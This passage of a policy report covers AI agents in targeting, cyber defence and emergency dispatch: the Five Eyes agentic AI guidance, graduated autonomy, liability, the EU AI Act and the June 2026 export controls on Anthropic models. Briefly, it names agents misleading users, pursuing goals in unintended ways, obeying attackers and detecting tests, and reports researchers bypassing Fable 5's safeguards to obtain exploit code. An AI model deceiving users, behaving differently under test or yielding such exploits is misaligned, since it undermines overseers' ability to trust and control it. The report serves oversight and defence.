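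Others blame people. In March, former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign told Albergotti (2026) that human error caused the strike (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). In October, the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), which also cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site. Anthropic's Claude was reportedly running inside Maven at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in this strike.

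These statements are compatible, because a person can approve a target that software recommended using old data. Palantir, Anthropic and the armed forces all have reasons to play down their own part. How much AI contributed remains unproven. The Pentagon could settle much of the dispute by releasing the findings of its investigation, which began in March according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. O'Connor reports that it had not released them by 26 November.

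At three minutes each, reviewing 1,000 targets would take one person 50 hours, as in the earlier example. An army has many reviewers and prepares some targets long in advance, so some may still have been reviewed carefully. But Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review targets, and that this leads to mistakes.

More time would not have been enough if reviewers had seen only the old record. Ordinary software could hold back any target whose use nobody had confirmed recently, even without the missing note, by checking the record's age. A flood agency could apply the same rule to a list of shelters that staff last checked a year ago.

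Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges. He thinks AI that copies existing military tasks can make the same error faster, and that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the result afterwards. Such errors also happen without AI, as in 1988, when an overwhelmed American warship crew shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people.

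Speed was easier to justify for threat warnings in the same war, because a late warning could get an aircrew killed, while a false one may lead to a detour. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports that an American air commander credits AI with cutting the time to send these warnings to aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds.

### The Five Eyes guidance

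The Five Eyes guidance on agentic AI came out on 30 April 2026, according to NSA (2026). In it, ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies divide the risks into five groups:

- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than its task requires, so that a mistake or theft does more damage.
- Design and configuration risks come from the way owners set an agent up, for example by connecting a component that nobody has vetted.
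- Behaviour risks include pursuing a goal in an unintended way, misleading users and obeying an attacker.
- Structural risks come from the connections between agents and tools, which let a fault in one spread to others.
- Accountability risks arise when several agents contribute to an outcome and nobody can work out which one caused it.

The agencies' main remedy for privilege risks is least privilege. For a sensitive action, the owner should issue access when the agent needs it and withdraw it when the job is done. Agents should never be able to change their own permissions.

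People should also decide in advance which actions need approval, because an agent that misjudges how dangerous an action is would probably also misjudge whether to ask about it. The agencies want approval for actions where a mistake would do serious harm, including system resets and the deletion of important records. They would hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

When an agent is uncertain, the agencies want it to stop and pass the problem to a person. But an agent may not notice that it is uncertain, as the triage tests showed. Owners therefore need triggers that do not depend on the agent's judgement, such as a sensor that has stopped reporting or a tool that has failed twice.

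Stopping an agent is not always safe. An agent that stops halfway through a repair could leave a server unusable, and a flood-warning agent that stops without telling anyone could leave a town unwarned. An agent's owner should choose a safe stopping point for each task and make sure someone is there to take over.

Rollback can mean undoing an action, restoring an earlier version of the agent or taking back authority the agent has misused. The agencies recommend being able to do all three. But restoring an older agent will not bring back deleted files, and no one can undo an unnecessary evacuation. Staff should practise reversing an action before they let an agent take it.

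### Widening authority in steps

Graduated autonomy means widening an agent's authority in steps as evidence of its reliability accumulates. The agencies recommend starting with restricted access and using continuous evaluation to decide whether to expand it or take it back. For an agent that isolates office workstations, a hospital might use four steps:

1. The agent makes recommendations that staff do not see until they have made their own decisions, and the team compares the two.
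2. The agent proposes each isolation, and a person approves it.
3. The agent isolates machines during working hours while a person watches.
4. The agent acts alone at any hour, up to a fixed number of machines.

The hospital has to decide how much evidence justifies each step. If an agent with error rate p makes n independent decisions, it has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of making no mistakes. For p = 1 per cent and n = 300, the chance is about 5 per cent. So 300 decisions without a mistake are reasonable evidence that the error rate is below 1 per cent, and equally strong evidence that it is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000.

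An agent that considers disconnecting 20 workstations a day makes 300 decisions in 15 days. If it considers disconnecting the patient-record server once a month, 300 decisions take 25 years. Frequent, minor actions are therefore good candidates for graduated autonomy, while the hospital would have to keep approving rare, serious ones or rely on exercises to test the agent. A good record with workstations is also weak evidence of how the agent will handle servers. The hospital should repeat its checks when the supplier changes the model.

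### Low-risk tasks and machine-speed defence

The agencies advise organisations to use agentic AI only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. This advice is hard to reconcile with some of their own governments' plans. The NCSC helped write the guidance and is building Cyber Shield. Two American agencies also helped write it, about a month after the White House promised rapid adoption.

The main reason to give agents more authority is that attackers will not wait. Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* that an organisation that delays adoption faces adversaries under no comparable constraint. They add that good rules require operational experience, which comes only from deploying agents. Yazdinejad and colleagues say that official procedures take minutes or longer, whereas their substation needed a response within milliseconds.

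However, the agencies note that security practices, tests and standards for agents are still immature. Until these improve, the agencies want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put reversibility ahead of efficiency. Dotterrer and colleagues at the US Army Cyber Institute also warn that many experimental defence agents learn in simulations that show them the whole network, whereas real defenders have partial and delayed information. They add that an agent trained on one network may need retraining before it can work on another of a different size.

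The substation example is a better argument for fixed automation than for agents built on language models. The divided triage system took about 13 seconds per alert, far too slow when a response is needed in milliseconds. Engineers can write and test a simple isolation rule in advance. Agents are more useful when the choice is complicated and there are at least seconds or minutes to make it.

There may be time for a person to approve an agent's actions. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest break-in to AISI's hardest network took more than five hours, so an analyst who could respond within ten minutes might have stopped it. But an attacker can take a damaging step within seconds once inside, and many organisations have nobody on duty at night. Those organisations have the strongest case for letting an agent isolate a workstation without approval.

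What Cyber Shield could do at first also depends on whether "low-risk" describes the action or the organisation. If it describes the action, Cyber Shield could begin with many tasks like isolating one office computer, which is low-risk even in a hospital. Blocking internet addresses nationwide or repairing energy systems without approval would not be low-risk on either reading. The agencies also say agents should never have broad or unrestricted access to critical systems. Britain would therefore have to keep people in charge of nationwide blocking and energy repairs, or show that its agents had become reliable enough to justify changing the advice.

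Graduated autonomy partly answers the argument about experience, because agents can build a record by taking minor actions and by making recommendations that nobody carries out. It cannot give them much experience of a major attack, which may come before anyone considers them ready. A government may then be tempted to give them more authority in a hurry. It would do better to decide beforehand which emergency powers the agents could have, for how long, and who could withdraw them.

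### What testing before deployment can show

Tests are best at checking the limits around an agent. A team can have the agent request a forbidden action and confirm that ordinary software blocks it. It can also cut off a data feed, withhold an approval or press the stop control during a task to see what happens. The team can measure how often the agent makes mistakes on known cases, but a few hundred cases will rarely reveal failures that happen once in 10,000.

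The agencies recommend testing an agent at different levels of autonomy, with different tools and access, and with and without other agents present. They warn that results can change with small differences in wording and that tests only partly reproduce real conditions. Models also often detect that they are being tested, which makes predictions about their behaviour in use less reliable.

An organisation should test its reviewers as well. Airport security services insert false images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them, and a security centre could put a few wrong recommendations among an agent's real ones. In an exercise, an emergency office could add recommendations that send people to a closed shelter or along a flooded road. The share of these errors that reviewers catch is a measure of how reliable their approval is. If they catch one in ten, adding more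 approvals will help less than giving them fewer decisions and better evidence.

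## Law, responsibility and dependence on suppliers

An agent is not a legal person and owns nothing, so if it wrongly disconnects a hospital's server or sends an ambulance to the wrong street, someone else has to answer for the harm. European law will soon be much stricter on software that helps handle emergency calls than on agents that defend networks. Organisations also depend on whoever controls the model behind their agent, as many learned in June 2026 when a US government order led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models.

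### Who may have to answer

Several parties could share the blame if a hospital's security agent disconnects a healthy patient-record server.

| Party | Possible duty | Possible failing |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Test the model and disclose its weaknesses | Kept quiet about a known tendency to misread routine updates |
| Supplier of the agent | Build in safe limits and explain them | Sold the agent with permission to disconnect any server |
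| Operator (the hospital) | Choose suitable permissions and supervise the agent | Left that permission on and had nobody on duty |
| State | Set and enforce rules, and run its own systems with care | Sent out a false warning that set off the agent |

An injured patient would usually claim against the hospital, which owed them a duty of care. The hospital could then try to recover the money from its supplier, but contracts often limit what a supplier has to pay.

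A wrong action does not prove that anyone was careless. In the earlier containment example, isolating the server made sense when the alarm had a 60 per cent chance of being real, but an agent that acts on such alarms will be wrong four times in ten. A court would have to ask whether the hospital chose a reasonable rule and prepared for the mistakes that rule would cause, for example by keeping essential records available offline.

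The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will make some claims easier. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they were not negligent. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If technical complexity makes a defect or its effect excessively difficult to prove, a court may presume it once the claimant shows that it is likely. Only individuals can claim, so the directive would help an injured patient but not a hospital that lost money.

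### Why the cause is hard to prove

Suppose a caller reports a collapse in Mill Lane. One agent transcribes the address as Hill Lane, another finds two Hill Lanes and picks the nearer, and a third sends the ambulance there. Each agent's supplier can blame the others. The transcript was wrong, but the mapping agent could have asked which street the caller meant, and the dispatch agent could have checked the location of the caller's phone.

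Yazdinejad and colleagues point out that regulators expect to find a person who made the decision. With an agent, designers, suppliers and operators may have made the relevant decisions months earlier. Investigators can rerun the case, but the model may produce a different output, and its supplier may have replaced it since.

Records may also show which agent acted without showing who controlled it. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) describes Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, where 17,000 people controlled 1.5 million agents. A badly configured database exposed 1.5 million of the agents' digital tokens, so someone other than an agent's owner could have acted in its name. An ambulance service would need to keep each agent's inputs, outputs, permissions and model version, and its contracts should state which supplier keeps which records.

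The family in the ambulance case would also have to prove that the delay caused the death. Suppose, for illustration, that 40 per cent of such patients survive if the ambulance is prompt and 20 per cent if it is late. The delay halved the patient's chance of survival, but the patient would probably have died even if the ambulance had been prompt. English courts do not normally compensate for a lost chance of survival, so the claim would probably fail. A hundred such delays would cause about 20 deaths, yet every family could lose in court. A regulator is in a better position because it can look for a pattern across many cases and require tests before anyone is hurt.

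### Emergency calls under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets duties for companies that provide AI systems and organisations that use them. The most demanding duties apply to "high-risk" systems. The Act's list of these, which Springlex (2024) reproduces, includes systems that classify emergency calls, dispatch emergency services or triage emergency patients. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives draft examples.

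| System | Draft classification |
|---|---|
| Software that rates the urgency of emergency calls and routes responders | High-risk |
| An assistant that listens for signs of a life-threatening emergency and advises the call-taker | High-risk |
| A wildfire system that recommends where to send crews | High-risk |
| Weather analysis that helps commanders position crews before a probable emergency | Exempt, because it is preparatory |
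| Transcription that picks out keywords | Not high-risk |
| Flood or wildfire forecasting with no link to dispatch | Not high-risk |

Software like that in the Copenhagen cardiac arrest trial would therefore be high-risk, even though a dispatcher made each decision. The Commission's treatment of transcription seems too lenient, since a wrong address in a transcript can delay an ambulance as much as a wrong urgency rating can. An agent that sends evacuation warnings does not clearly fit the category, because it does not dispatch anyone.

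According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a supplier cannot avoid the high-risk category simply by adding a person to approve the output or by dividing the work among several agents. The Commission would treat linked agents that together serve a high-risk purpose as one system.

An ambulance service that adapts a general-purpose assistant to rank emergency calls changes the system's intended purpose and takes on the duties of a high-risk system's provider, possibly without realising it. Under rules reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the original provider must then share documentation and known weaknesses and give access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it clearly specified that its product should not be turned into a high-risk system. However, the European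 Commission would not let a developer promote a product for high-risk uses and then exclude those uses in its terms of service.

These guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. The Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy (2026).

### Infrastructure, cyber security and national security

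The AI Act treats an AI system in critical infrastructure as high-risk if it is a safety component, meaning roughly that it protects people or equipment from harm. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* lists digital infrastructure, road traffic, water, gas, heating and electricity. Software that detects anomalies in an electricity grid to support decisions about shutting it down would be high-risk, but software that monitors the grid's communications for intruders and only alerts security staff would not.

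The difference comes from a passage in the Act's preamble, quoted by Mishcon de Reya, that excludes components used solely for cyber security. Hospitals are not on the infrastructure list, so a hospital's containment agent would probably not be subject to the high-risk duties unless it counted as a safety component of a regulated product such as a medical device. McCann FitzGerald notes that systems outside the infrastructure category can be high-risk in this way.

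An agent that can disconnect a hospital's records may therefore face none of the strict duties that will apply to software that only advises a call-taker. The hospital must still manage its cyber risks under NIS2, the EU's general cyber security law, but that law was not written with AI agents in mind.

The exclusion makes sense for software that only raises alarms, but it is harder to defend for an agent that can isolate part of a substation, because a mistake could cut off electricity. Under the Digital Omnibus, an amendment of July 2026, AI systems count as safety components if their failure would endanger health and safety. The courts have not yet settled whether this covers such an agent. A regulator could argue that it does, while the supplier could reply that the agent's only purpose is cyber security.

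National security has a much broader exemption. The Act does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a company runs them. A model that only advises ministers in a confrontation with another state is therefore exempt. If a government also used it to dispatch ambulances in a flood, the exemption would no longer apply. Britain is outside the EU, so the Act would not normally govern Cyber Shield's work on British networks.

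### The postponed dates and the duties to come

The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties for the uses on the Act's list, including emergency calls and critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It postponed the duties for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

A system already in use by the relevant date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. An ambulance service that buys a dispatch system in 2027 could therefore use it for almost three years before the duties apply. Replacing the model inside it might count as a significant change, and the duties would then apply sooner.

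Once the duties apply, providers will have to manage risks, keep technical documentation and build systems that record their own activity. They must also design each system so that people can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. The Act requires overseers to be aware of automation bias, though awareness alone may not prevent it.

Organisations that use high-risk systems will have to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. Most public bodies must also assess the effects on people's rights before using a listed system. Providers must report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, but within 10 if someone has died and within two if critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted.

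The Omnibus also makes it easier to test for bias. Providers and users may process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, if nothing else would reveal the bias and they meet strict conditions. The Omnibus mentions cases in which a system's outputs influence its later inputs, as in the example of the two flooded districts. But it does not require users to look for bias.

### American policy and standards

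The United States has relied more on policy and voluntary standards. In its Cyber Strategy of 6 March 2026, quoted by Just Security, the White House promised to adopt agentic AI quickly, but that promise does not settle who would compensate a hospital for an agent's mistake.

NIST is developing standards for agents through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. This work covers how agents prove their identity and get permission to act. Both matter for liability, because investigators cannot trace an action to an operator if several agents share one identity. NIST's standards are voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a contract makes them compulsory.

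| Measure | Legal force |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| European Commission's draft guidelines | Not binding |
| US Cyber Strategy | Government policy, with no duties for private operators |
| NIST standards | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires them |
| Five Eyes guidance on agentic AI | Advice |
| US export controls | Binding, and in June 2026 effective immediately |

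Guidance can still affect a court case. If a hospital ignored official advice to give its agent only the access it needed, a claimant could use this as evidence of carelessness. A hospital that followed the advice would have a better defence, though not a certain one.

### Defensive actions abroad

Suppose a power company's agent blocks an attack coming through a foreign network and cuts off a hospital there. Nobody chose this action when it happened, but the hospital's government may still want to hold the company's home state responsible. Yazdinejad and colleagues argue that international law is hard to apply to such cases because ideas such as sovereignty and attribution depend on identifiable human intent.

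The argument is too broad. The UN International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility do not make intent a general requirement, although particular rules may require it. A state is responsible for what its own agencies do, so if Britain's Cyber Shield blocked the hospital under the NCSC's control, the government could not avoid responsibility by saying that no official had chosen the target. But a private company's actions normally count as the state's only if the state instructed, directed or controlled them. This is a serious gap, since Yazdinejad and colleagues expect private operators to run most defensive agents. The injured state could argue that its neighbour should have prevented the harm, but governments disagree about how far this duty applies in cyberspace.

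Intent matters when a government decides how to respond, because an accident and a hostile act call for different reactions. International law also lets a state answer a wrongful act with countermeasures that would otherwise be illegal, but only against the state responsible. An agent that blocks a hijacked computer may be acting against another victim, and it can rarely establish within milliseconds who is behind an attack.

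Yazdinejad and colleagues would hold people accountable for the limits they set before an agent acts. Under this approach, a company that allowed its agent to block foreign addresses would be accountable when the agent did so. They find that the G7, OECD and UN frameworks offer general principles but few operational rules of this kind.

Researchers writing in Just Security propose rules for highly autonomous agents that carry out attacks, and doubt that a complete ban would succeed. States would promise not to use these agents against nuclear command systems, and would confirm that existing norms protecting civilians and critical infrastructure apply to these agents. In the United States, high-risk offensive operations would need executive-level approval and a written risk assessment. Requiring similar approval before a defensive agent is permitted to act abroad would give investigators a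 human decision to examine.

### The export controls of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for selected cyber defenders. On 12 June the US government ordered the company to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) notes that this included the company's own foreign staff.

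Anthropic could not check every user's nationality immediately, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. An American official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

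| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The government issues the order, and Anthropic disables both models |
| 26 June | The government lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could do the same, including Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model, meaning that its developer publishes its parameters and others can run it on their own machines. If so, the order did little to keep this ability from attackers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion,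 and the government's letter had not given specific details of its concern.

The partial release on 26 June covered more than 100 companies and institutions (Fatimah, *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*, 2026). The controls stayed in place for every organisation the government had not approved (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). On 30 June, Anthropic was still discussing with the government how to restore Mythos 5 to its other partners, including foreign ones, so allied defenders had to wait longer than some American companies.

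According to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity in return for the end of the controls. It also added a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Security teams that had tested their agents before 12 June therefore got back a service that behaved differently.

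Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants the law to set out a transparent process for doing so. This is reasonable for defenders as well as developers, because a hospital can prepare for a rule more easily than for an order that takes effect with little warning.

### Reducing dependence

The order alarmed America's allies. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, cited it at the G7 as a warning about relying on American technology, according to The State of AI. Csernatoni and Pawlak see it as evidence that one government can suddenly change who has access to the best models for cyber work. In a commentary for RUSI, Aybars Tuncdogan points to other risks, such as price rises, changes in a supplier's policies and the exposure of secret code to an outside company.

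A country can respond by building its own models, using open-weight ones or buying from several suppliers.

| Remedy | What it protects against | Main costs and limits |
|---|---|---|
| National models | Foreign orders and exposure of secrets | Very expensive, and probably weaker than the best commercial models |
| Open-weight models | Sudden loss of access | The operator needs its own computers and staff, and has to test and secure the model |
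| Several suppliers | Failure or policy change at one company | Repeated testing, and little protection if one government controls them all |

Tuncdogan does not think Britain can compete with the largest AI companies in everything. He would reserve national capability for the most sensitive work, such as examining classified code, and build much of it on open-source models. Defenders would use the best commercial models for the rest. They would also share performance data, with sensitive details removed, so the government could see where the national tools were falling behind.

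An operator that has its own copy of an open-weight model and the computers to run it can keep using the model whatever its developer or a foreign government decides. But the operator also has to correct the model's faults, which could include bias like that CrowdStrike found in code written by DeepSeek's open-weight model. An attacker can also study an identical copy in private, which makes prompt injection easier to practise.

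In June, an organisation that had spread its risk across Anthropic and OpenAI would still have depended on one government for access to both companies' new models. On the day of Mythos's partial release, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners approved by the US government, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The Next Web (2026) attributes this to similar government pressure. A European or locally run open-weight model would have been a better backup, even if less capable.

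Tuncdogan also suggests a British platform that can switch between models. It would send routine work to the best commercial model and secret work to a local one, keep its own logs and prevent any one supplier from seeing everything. This would make it easier to change supplier, but a fault in the platform could affect every organisation using it.

Greenberg Traurig advises companies to find every tool, including autonomous agents, that could call a restricted model, and to check whether a replacement meets their data rules and whether it needs new validation. For a security agent, validation would mean repeating the tests for false alarms, missed attacks and prompt injection.

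During the June interruption, most of Anthropic's customers could have switched to its older models. A hospital or ambulance service can prepare for the next interruption by testing an older or local model in advance, giving it narrower permissions and rehearsing the switch. It should also practise working without a model, in case a disaster cuts its internet connection.
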